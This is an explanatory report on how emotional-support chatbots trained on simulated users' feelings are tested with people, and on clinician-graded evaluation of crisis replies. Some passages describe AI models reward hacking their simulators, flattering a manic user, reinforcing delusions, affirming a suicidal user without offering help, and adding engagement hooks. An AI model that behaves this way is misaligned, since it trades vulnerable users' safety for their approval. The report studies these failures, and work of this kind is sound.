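A simulated user's mood is a guess at how a person would feel, so several teams have also tested their trained models with people. Some participants read a finished conversation between the model and a simulated user, some chose between replies to a stranger's message, and some played a character and talked to chatbots themselves. Their answers are more valuable the more directly they experienced the support. People with a real problem, who have to live with what the chatbot suggested, experience it most directly.

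### Reading a finished conversation

Wei and colleagues had three annotators rate conversations from 100 scenarios that the models had not been trained on. Each annotator read all 500 conversations from the five systems in random order, without knowing which system had produced each one. They gave each conversation one score from 0 to 4, covering empathy, relevance, helpfulness and coherence.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | SAGE score | Human rating |
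|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 2.3 |
| Emotion reward, uniform practice | 72.0 | 3.0 |
| Emotion reward, 24 user states sampled equally | 69.4 | 2.7 |
| Emotion reward, groups with the most varied scores | 68.5 | 2.9 |
| Full dual loop | 79.2 | 3.5 |

The annotators largely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their ratings also closely matched the simulated user's emotion score, with a correlation of 0.95 across the five systems. The plain emotion reward accounts for 0.7 points of the improvement and the dual loop for another 0.5.

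As in SAGE's own validation, part of that agreement may come from annotators seeing the simulated user's reactions in the transcripts. For example, the illustrator whose partner dismisses her art says an angry goodbye to both the untrained model and the model trained with uniform practice. With the dual-loop model, she ends by reflecting on how small she had let herself become. To remove this clue, a team could cut each transcript just before the user's reaction and ask a second group of annotators to rate the model's last reply.

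The size of the gain is also uncertain. The dual loop beat uniform practice by only 0.06 points on ESC-Eval's four-point scale, but the annotators put the gap at 0.5. They may have noticed qualities that the model judge missed, or the conversations they read may have suited the method better.

### Choosing between replies

In the study by Huang and colleagues, annotators judged replies without seeing how the user reacted to them. The team took 50 unfinished conversations, each ending with a message from the user, and had three models write the next reply. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology each judged 30 of these conversations. They saw the replies in random order, without the models' names, and picked the one they preferred or declared a tie.

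Of 450 judgements, 15 were ties. Of the other 435, 224 (51.5 per cent) favoured CARE, the model trained on changing rubrics; 107 favoured RLVER; and 104 favoured MICA.

CARE's lead is unlikely to be chance. Each conversation received nine judgements on average, and people who look at the same three replies tend to agree, so their votes aren't independent. But even if everyone judging the same conversation had agreed, leaving in effect 50 votes, the standard error would be about seven points, and CARE's share is 18 points above the third expected by chance.

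CARE had one advantage in this test, because its rubric generator had learned from people's choices between replies and the 50 conversations came from held-out examples in the same collection. The result therefore shows that the reward learned what such annotators like, but not whether seekers like the same things.

The near tie between RLVER and MICA is harder to explain, because the three model judges scored MICA 18 to 32 points higher on SAGE. If the 211 votes for these two models were independent, people are unlikely to prefer MICA by much more than 56 to 44. MICA may help more in later turns, which a test of single replies can't measure. It may also have learned replies that please simulated users more than they please people. Only a test in which people talk to both models for many turns could distinguish these explanations.

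Wang and colleagues, who built the PERM reward from several viewpoints, had members of the public compare replies instead of specialists. They recruited 68 people aged 18 to 68 through the online platform CloudResearch Connect. For each comparison, every participant saw five cases drawn from 80 written scenarios, with two replies in random order. Participants judged which reply better understood the user's emotions and tried to take care of them and, separately, which would better resolve the situation or make people feel better.

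The paper's headline result is that over 70 per cent of participants preferred PERM. The table gives PERM's share of preferences as percentages, showing where that figure holds and where the result was weaker.

| Scenarios | PERM compared with | Empathy | Handling the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday exchanges | Untrained model | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Everyday exchanges | Model trained on a general reward model | 50.0% | 61.1% |
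| Difficult social situations (EQ-Bench 3) | Model trained on a general reward model | 66.7% | 72.2% |

These percentages look like counts of people. Ten people out of 16 make 62.5 per cent, and 9, 11, 12 and 13 out of 18 make the other four figures. Two groups of 16 and two of 18 also add up to 68. If so, the 72.2 per cent is 13 people out of 18, and tossing a coin 18 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The paper's margin of 9.3 points either way would fit 90 independent votes, five from each of 18 people. But five answers from one person aren't independent, so the real margin is wider.

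One of PERM's published cases shows how much an outside reader has to assume about a user's feelings. Emily, a stay-at-home mother, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful and quiet. The untrained model calls this wonderful and asks about her plans. The PERM model calls such moments "a little bittersweet" and tells her that she deserves this peace. The paper presents the second reply as deeper because the scenario describes the quiet moment as rare, which hints at exhaustion. The paper also includes Emily's annoyed reaction to the first reply, but both Emily and her reaction are invented. A real mother who was enjoying the quiet might wonder why the chatbot thought she was sad.

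### Playing the person in distress

Zhu and colleagues built a human arena for EIBench in which each tester played a character with a given background, manner of speaking and goal. The tester talked with two anonymous models side by side, then chose the one that had handled the scenario better. Testers considered both how they felt as the character and what the scene required, such as calming a customer without giving way on a limit.

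Zhu and colleagues first ran a trial round and kept the 42 testers who matched expert judgements on more than 70 per cent of the checked items. These testers compared pairs of models in 4,416 "battles", with at least 450 for each of the 15 models. The team turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points means the higher-rated side should win about 64 per cent of the time. Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, so the team shuffled the battles 50 times and averaged the ratings.

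| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max as user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Rank with people | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1616 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1593 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1548 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 1478 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1316 |

By these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 60 per cent of battles and Qwen3-8B in about 85 per cent, although both simulated users had ranked Claude first. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues sampled, Claude spoke as an outside helper more often than the Gemini models did. Kimi sometimes wrote its private thoughts in the middle of a reply, which several testers found unnatural. A policy trained with either simulated user therefore has little incentive to learn the habits that people preferred, or to drop the ones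 that bothered them.

The agreement between people and simulators, 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is also partly due to two weak models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which come last on all three lists. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published ranks fall to 0.71 and 0.52. The simulators can tell poor supporters from good ones but are less reliable at ranking the good ones, a ranking that developers of a strong model need.

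The arena included only existing models, so nobody in it talked to the models that Zhu and colleagues had trained, and their predicted rankings remain untested with people. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 22.4 with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, which would place it second among the 15 models, and 16.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would place it around tenth. Before training, the same model came last with people.

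A direct comparison of the two versions would need about 200 battles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60 to 40 preference, less than a twentieth of the number the team has already run.

Playing a character still differs from needing help. The tester knows the character's goal from the start, while a distressed person may discover what they want only as they talk. The tester also doesn't have to live with the character's problem or the consequences of the chatbot's advice, such as a sister's reaction to an angry message it persuaded the character to send. Screening adds another difference. It made the votes more consistent by removing people whose taste differed from the experts', but people seeking support have varied tastes.

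### People with problems of their own

The main tests of RLVER, MICA and Kardia-R1 did not involve people seeking support. Wang and colleagues used simulated users to judge RLVER's support, Yuan's team used a language model to judge Kardia-R1, and *MICA* used three emotional benchmarks, one made of multiple-choice questions and two scored by language models. The human votes on RLVER and MICA came from Huang's team, which was developing a competing method.

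People with real problems have tested other chatbots, some in formal trials. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat mental illness. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group.

Therabot's comparison with a waiting list is much stronger evidence of benefit than any arena can give, but it only tests whether using the chatbot is better than waiting without it. It can't show which part of the training helped, and Therabot was trained on dialogues written by experts, without simulated users.

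Studies of whether people feel heard come closer to what an emotion score is meant to measure. In experiments that Yin, Jia and Wakslak published in 2024, people described a situation in their lives and received a reply. They felt more heard by AI-written replies than by replies from other people, but less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

RLVER's training prompt tells the policy that it is chatting with a friend and rewards it in that role. A remark such as "I would have exploded too" may comfort someone who hears it from a friend, but a seeker who knows the speaker is a program may find it hollow. Asking annotators to choose between two replies may not reveal this loss, since both replies come from programs and may be affected equally.

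Ye's team came closest to testing the scoring itself. They compared a model's ratings with those of 50 people who had talked to chatbots about their own problems, but they did not compare a model before and after training.

The month-long trials by Fang's and Kirk's teams did not compare training rewards either. The sycophancy experiments suggest that it is not enough to ask people how they feel.

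### A trial of the training itself

To learn whether training on simulated emotion helps people, researchers would have to give real people seeking support the same base model with and without that training, and change nothing else. They could use Qwen3-8B before and after EIBench training, or RLVER's base model and its trained versions, which are public along with the code.

Both versions need the same instructions, length limit and display, with any private reasoning hidden. The untrained version should also get the best prompt the team can find beforehand. Otherwise, the team might credit training with an improvement, such as dropping bullet points, that a sentence of instruction could have achieved.

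Participants would be adults with a current worry like those used in training, such as a failed exam or a relative who won't answer calls. The researchers would screen out anyone at risk of self-harm and keep a clinician on call. A computer would randomly assign each person to one version of the chatbot. Participants would know they were talking to an AI, as users of a real product should, but neither they nor the staff collecting their answers would know which version each person had.

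Each person should use only one version. Letting everyone try both, as in Ye's study, takes fewer people to compare ratings, but any effect of the first conversation on a person's mood would carry over into the second. It would also be impossible to tell which version had caused a change three weeks later.

| Time | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before the first conversation | Distress about the problem, loneliness, whom the person has already told |
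| Straight after it | Distress again, and how well the person felt understood |
| Over the next four weeks | How often and how long the person returns to the chatbot |
| Four weeks later | Distress, loneliness, dependence on the chatbot, contact with friends, and what the person did about the problem |

Before the trial begins, the researchers should commit to distress after four weeks as the main outcome. Distress straight after the conversation is closer to what the reward measures, so a trained model may well do better on it. The trial should test whether that relief lasts and whether it has drawbacks.

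The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers often treat 0.2 standard deviations as a small effect. It means that a random person from the trained group would do better than a random person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_1 + z_2)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 390$$

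Here *d* is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the total risk of a false alarm in either direction at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of this size. Halving the effect to 0.1 would quadruple the number of people needed to nearly 1,600 per group.

People also drop out. If a fifth of them don't answer after four weeks, the trial has to start with about 490 per group, or 980 in all. Adjusting for each person's initial distress reduces the number needed. If distress at the start and the end correlate at 0.5, it falls by a quarter, to about 290 per group before allowing for dropouts. Nobody knows that correlation in advance, so a cautious team would plan for the larger number.

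PERM's 68 participants and CARE's 15 annotators were enough to detect strong preferences between replies, but far too few to detect a small difference in how people fare.

Cost helps explain why nobody starts by testing with people. Wang and colleagues kept the judge's fees for a PERM training run below $30. In the tutoring study by Dou and colleagues, each conversation with a person cost $5.33. At that rate, 980 first conversations would cost about $5,200, and the follow-up questions, screening and clinician's time would add much more. The total would still be small compared with the cost of launching a support chatbot to the public.

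A third group, whose members could spend the same time writing about their problem without a chatbot, would make the trial more useful but about 50% larger. A trial with only the two chatbot groups could show that the trained version beats the untrained one, but not whether either helps more than time spent on the problem. Liu's study of human supporters also left that question open.

The researchers could use the same conversations to test the reward directly. After the trial, they could give each conversation to the model that played the user in training, ask it to predict the seeker's emotion score, and compare the prediction with what the seeker reported right after the conversation. A high correlation would support training on simulated emotion.

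The model's errors would be just as informative. If it overestimates how good people feel mainly when the chatbot has taken their side, developers would know which bias to remove. The comparison should include both groups, because if the policy has learned to exploit its simulator, the gap between predicted and reported feelings would be wider in the trained group.

A trial of this size can't rule out rare harm. If 2 per cent of seekers were as susceptible as the users the model learned to single out in Williams's experiment, a group of 390 would contain about eight of them, too few for a reliable comparison. Even if nobody in the group came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8 per cent, or 8,000 per million users. Researchers would have to read the most isolated participants' conversations individually, and a company that released the model would have to keep looking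 for cases of serious harm after launch.

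## Clinician-graded training for crisis and other sensitive conversations

A company can't screen out chatbot users at risk of self-harm the way researchers can exclude them from a trial. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 0.15 per cent share hasn't changed, about 1.5 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

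### Why comfort is the wrong target

The student who failed her exam can probably tell whether a reply helped her, but a person in crisis may not be able to. A man in a manic episode may love a chatbot that praises his plan to put his savings into an idea he had at four in the morning, and resent one that asks when he last slept. Someone planning suicide may mainly want nobody to interfere. A policy trained on how these users feel after each reply would learn to praise the investment plan and not to interfere with the suicide plan.

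Clinicians can set a standard that doesn't depend on the user's approval. In one of OpenAI's example conversations, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously, then says plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts. It offers calming exercises and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or the American crisis line, 988. Of these steps, contradicting the user is the most likely to lower a score based on the user's emotions.

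A safer reply can still be warm. Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI built *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis conversations written by clinicians, partly because earlier tests mostly rewarded refusal. They cite research showing that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help.

### What OpenAI's clinicians did

OpenAI published its account six months after withdrawing an overly agreeable GPT-4o update. The account describes five steps: define the possible harms, start measuring them, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model and the product, and measure again. OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and explain which replies are good or bad. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

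The company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on this project, each doing one or more of four tasks.

| Clinicians' task | Role in training | Role in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing ideal replies | Could be examples to imitate, but OpenAI doesn't say | Could be reference answers, but OpenAI doesn't say |
| Analysing the model's replies | Not stated | Not stated |
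| Rating the safety of replies from different models | Could be a reward signal, but OpenAI doesn't say | Produced the published comparisons |
| Advising on the approach | Indirect, since OpenAI teaches the model with guides that experts reviewed | Indirect, since OpenAI also measures the model against those guides |

OpenAI writes that it "post-trained" the model, meaning that it continued training the model after the initial training on text. It doesn't name the algorithm or say how many examples it used, how many clinicians rated each reply, whether they knew which model had written it, or what happened when they disagreed. The account shows that clinicians graded replies in testing and informed the training, but it doesn't show that their grades were ever used as a reward.

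A company could cheaply use the clinicians' guide in training by having a language model score thousands of practice replies against it and training on those scores. OpenAI uses language models as graders in its tests (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), but it hasn't said whether the same graders supply training rewards.

Despite expert involvement, the published example replies also contain habits a critic might object to. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, the chatbot replies that it wants to add to what people offer, not replace them. It then promises to be available anytime and ends with a question. That promise would count as an engagement hook on the *EUDAIMONIA* checklist, though the reply also clearly encourages the user to turn to other people.

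### What the published reductions mean

OpenAI measured the new model in three ways. The first and third rows compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the second compares it with GPT-4o.

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies in real use (estimate) | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
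| Replies that followed the guides, scored automatically | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

Clinicians' grades show the smallest improvement. A 39 per cent fall in undesired replies still leaves 61 for every 100 that GPT-4o gave on these difficult cases. By the automated score, the share of replies that broke the guide on psychosis and mania fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a cut of 89 per cent. The gap may exist because the comparisons started from different models, or because the automated graders are more lenient than clinicians. OpenAI published no comparison in which both graded the same pair of models, so outsiders can't tell.

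The estimates from real use have a different weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting rare events produces many false alarms. If 100 in every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, a detector that caught 90 of them but also flagged one in a thousand ordinary messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged message in twelve would be a real case. Unless a second check removed the false alarms, a fall in undesired replies would mostly reflect replies to people who weren't in crisis.

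Critics can also object that OpenAI chose its own test cases, building the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. This favours any new model that makes different mistakes. If two models each fail 5 per cent of conversations but never the same ones, the first will score 0 and the second 100 on a test made up of the first model's failures. OpenAI replies that an easy test soon stops showing progress, and it warns that its scores don't represent ordinary use. Both points are fair, but they don't remove the bias in a before-and-after comparison.

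An independent test gives better support for the direction of the change. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges scored. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The older models were available only through the developer API, so they may have behaved differently in the public apps. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations but didn't pick the test cases.

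### Long conversations and later models

A model that recognises a crisis in the first message may miss one that develops over forty messages. For the October update, OpenAI collected long conversations that were likely to cause failures and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable on them. It added its tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania to its standard checks, starting with the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* in November 2025. By March 2026, the system card for GPT-5.4 (the safety report that accompanies the release) included tests with simulated users in extended conversations about mental health, reliance and self-harm. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on the same kind of test.

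In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described a further change, in which a separate model writes short factual notes when a conversation raises a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context matters and how long the chatbot should consider it. OpenAI also changed its training so the model would recognise warning signs that build up gradually.

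In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies rose by 50 per cent, and in those about harm to others, by 16 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these figures don't show how many replies are still unsafe. A 50 per cent rise could be from 40 to 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent of replies unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent unsafe.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. It also describes post-training protections for users under 18, including limits on emotional reliance and romantic role-play. A year earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) had rated chatbots an unacceptable risk for teenagers' mental health support, even though they had become better at handling explicit suicide content.

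The same month, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open test that more than 80 licensed experts helped to build. It covers everyday stress and caring for others as well as emergencies. According to a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria.

Other companies' published work with clinicians also concerns testing. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now report results on HealthBench, OpenAI's open test of health conversations. It selects 610 mental health conversations from that test, a selection checked by clinicians, and finds the leading models statistically tied. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access for its evaluation. None of this shows whether either company trains on clinicians' grades. OpenAI comes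 closest to documenting the practice, with ideal replies, ratings and guides that clinicians helped produce, but even its fullest accounts don't explain how a clinician's grade leads to a training update.

### Warmth without action

*DistressBench* gives the most detailed picture of how well current models meet clinicians' criteria. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For most conversations, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, drafted a rubric from the clinician's notes. The clinicians reworded 88.5 per cent of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 1 to 20, and a model's score is the share of the total weight it earns.

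The best of 25 models scored 88.4 per cent and the median model 71.4 per cent. Replies that the clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7 per cent, though the clinicians could see the rubric. The median score was 98.2 per cent for avoiding moralising and 94.5 per cent for avoiding harmful content, but only 46 per cent for calming a crisis. Several models met more than 85 per cent of the criteria for compassion but less than 50 per cent of those for calming a crisis.

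In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it then missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had asked for. Most of these conversations still offered some route to human help, though usually a generic or incomplete one. Rein and colleagues put the share at 94.5 per cent, after a language model sorted 200 of the conversations and one of the team checked a subset. Longer replies scored higher, and adjusting for length moved the top model to seventh place.

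In one experiment, for each criterion that a model had failed, Rein and colleagues showed the model two unlabelled replies, its own and one that met the criterion. They asked which was the better message to send. In a second round, they revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. Cases where the model could identify the right reply but didn't prefer it made up 85 per cent of the lost weight. A developer who asks a language model which crisis reply is better, without giving it a clinician's criteria, may therefore train the policy towards the omissions that clinicians want to correct.

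Developers can't simply use this rubric as a reward, because the team doesn't license the test as training data and has kept half of it private. Training on the criteria would make the test useless for finding faults.

### How far clinicians agree

A clinician's grade is a good training target only if other clinicians would give a similar one. In OpenAI's review, pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. How good that is depends on how often they would agree by chance, which OpenAI doesn't report. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

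$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If observed agreement is 74 per cent and each clinician marks half the replies as undesirable, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. If observed agreement is the same but each clinician marks only a fifth of the replies as undesirable, chance agreement is 68 per cent and kappa is 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.19, which is poor.

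*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found far less agreement. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then rated 360 replies on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. Their intraclass correlations, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where errors could be fatal, and least about attention-deficit disorder.

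Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists' ratings differed because of their priorities, not carelessness. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave most weight to cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the ratings erases these positions. Suppose an immediate referral to a crisis line earns 5, 2 and 2 from the three psychiatrists, while a bland reply earns 3 from each. Both average 3, so a reward model trained on the averages would learn to score them equally, although none of the psychiatrists did.

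Other teams report much higher agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated simulated conversations about suicide risk had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. In *DistressBench*, pairs of clinicians had a kappa of 0.64 on whether a reply met a criterion. Much of the difference probably comes from asking specific questions, since it is easier to agree on whether a reply names a crisis line than on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for empathy.

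But that agreement doesn't show that the criterion was right. The clinician who wrote a conversation's rubric had already settled the hard question of what the reply should do, and the raters only checked whether it did. Standards written with experts can also conflict. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) treats referral to professional care as the best reply to someone with psychosis and any other advice from a model as a risk, because nobody has shown that it is safe. By that standard, the calming exercises in OpenAI's example reply would count against it.

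Agreement also drops sharply when clinicians judge individual turns. In *DistressBench*, their labels for each turn had a kappa of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for their labels of the final reply in the same conversations. Developers who used these per-turn labels to decide which turns to reward would be training mostly on noise.

### Automated graders in place of clinicians

Clinicians can't read every practice reply, so the realistic proposal is to have a language model grade the replies as they would. The published comparisons look encouraging. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk mental health conversations, the automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus on risk severity in 82.5 per cent of cases, while pairs of clinicians matched each other in 75.3 per cent. The study of suicide-risk conversations likewise reports agreement of 0.81 between its judge and the clinicians' consensus,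 compared with 0.77 among the clinicians.

These figures don't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus contains fewer errors than one person's opinion. Suppose three clinicians and a judge each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

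The majority of the three is right 93.9 per cent of the time, so the judge agrees with it in

$$0.85 \times 0.939 + 0.15 \times 0.061 \approx 0.807$$

of cases. A judge exactly as good as each clinician would therefore appear to beat them by six points, close to the seven-point gap in *K-Bench*.

*DistressBench* offers a fairer comparison. It reports a kappa of 0.73 between its panel and individual clinicians, though the panel has the same advantage because it is a majority vote of three models. One of the three, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored lowest of all 25 models at writing the replies itself. Applying a clinician's criterion is evidently much easier than meeting it unprompted, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use cheap graders in training.

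These checks used replies from models that hadn't been trained against the judge. Such training would push a model toward replies that the judge overrates, so clinicians would need to grade fresh samples at intervals. OpenAI reports how often its experts agree with one another, but the most useful number it could add is how often its automated graders agree with them.

### Following the guide and helping the person

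In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's tests for mental health, reliance and self-harm measure only whether the model broke the company's policy. He cares most about whether the reply helped or harmed the user. The objection is sound, and it also applies to independent tests. Rein and colleagues state that their test doesn't measure real-world harm, and they found only weak evidence that its score matches clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

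The best answer to this objection is that outcomes are hard to test. A trial would have to give some suicidal people the reply that clinicians consider worse, and it would need an enormous number of participants to detect a difference in deaths. Hospitals face the same difficulty with rare disasters and often settle for checking whether staff followed a procedure that experts have good reason to trust. That is a reasonable compromise for crisis replies, provided that companies don't present compliance as proof of benefit. Companies could also measure an intermediate step, such as how often people who receive a crisis line's details use them.

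### Two replies to one person

Suppose a man writes late at night that his family would be better off without him. He says he has made up his mind, wants company, and doesn't want to hear about hotlines.

The warm reply tells him that his exhaustion makes sense and that he owes nobody an explanation, and promises to stay as long as he likes without mentioning hotlines. The safer reply thanks him for telling the chatbot and asks directly whether he is thinking of killing himself tonight. It acknowledges that he didn't want to hear about hotlines but gives him a hotline number anyway. It also asks who could come and sit with him, and asks him to put anything he might use to hurt himself out of reach. A third, curt reply contains only the hotline number.

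The table scores all three on invented criteria in the style of *DistressBench*. The last row gives the emotion score a simulated user might report after each reply, from a starting score of 40.

| Criterion | Weight | Warm reply | Safer reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicide | 20 | No | Yes | No |
| Gives a crisis line he can reach now | 18 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Helps him keep away from means of harm | 15 | No | Yes | No |
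| Suggests someone who could be with him | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| Shows compassion | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is short enough to take in | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Rubric score** | 80 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| **Emotion score** | | 48 | 34 | 30 |

The emotion score ranks the warm reply first, so GRPO would make that reply more probable. The rubric ranks it last, below the curt reply, so if a policy produced only those two, training on the rubric would teach it to recite a phone number. Having the policy imitate good crisis replies first would help avoid this.

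Adding the two scores together is risky because no single weighting is safe for every conversation. With the emotion score divided by 100, the safer reply beats the warm one once the rubric has about 16 per cent of the weight. If the safer reply had met fewer criteria and scored 0.45, the rubric would need about 35 per cent. Once a conversation shows signs of serious risk, it would be better to score replies only on the clinicians' criteria.

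That rule depends on noticing the risk. A man who asks for help with a short story about a farewell may not say outright that the story is about him, and his pleasure at a well-written page would still count as a reward. Transluce found that recent models still agree to help with such writing even when the details suggest the user is describing their own suicide.
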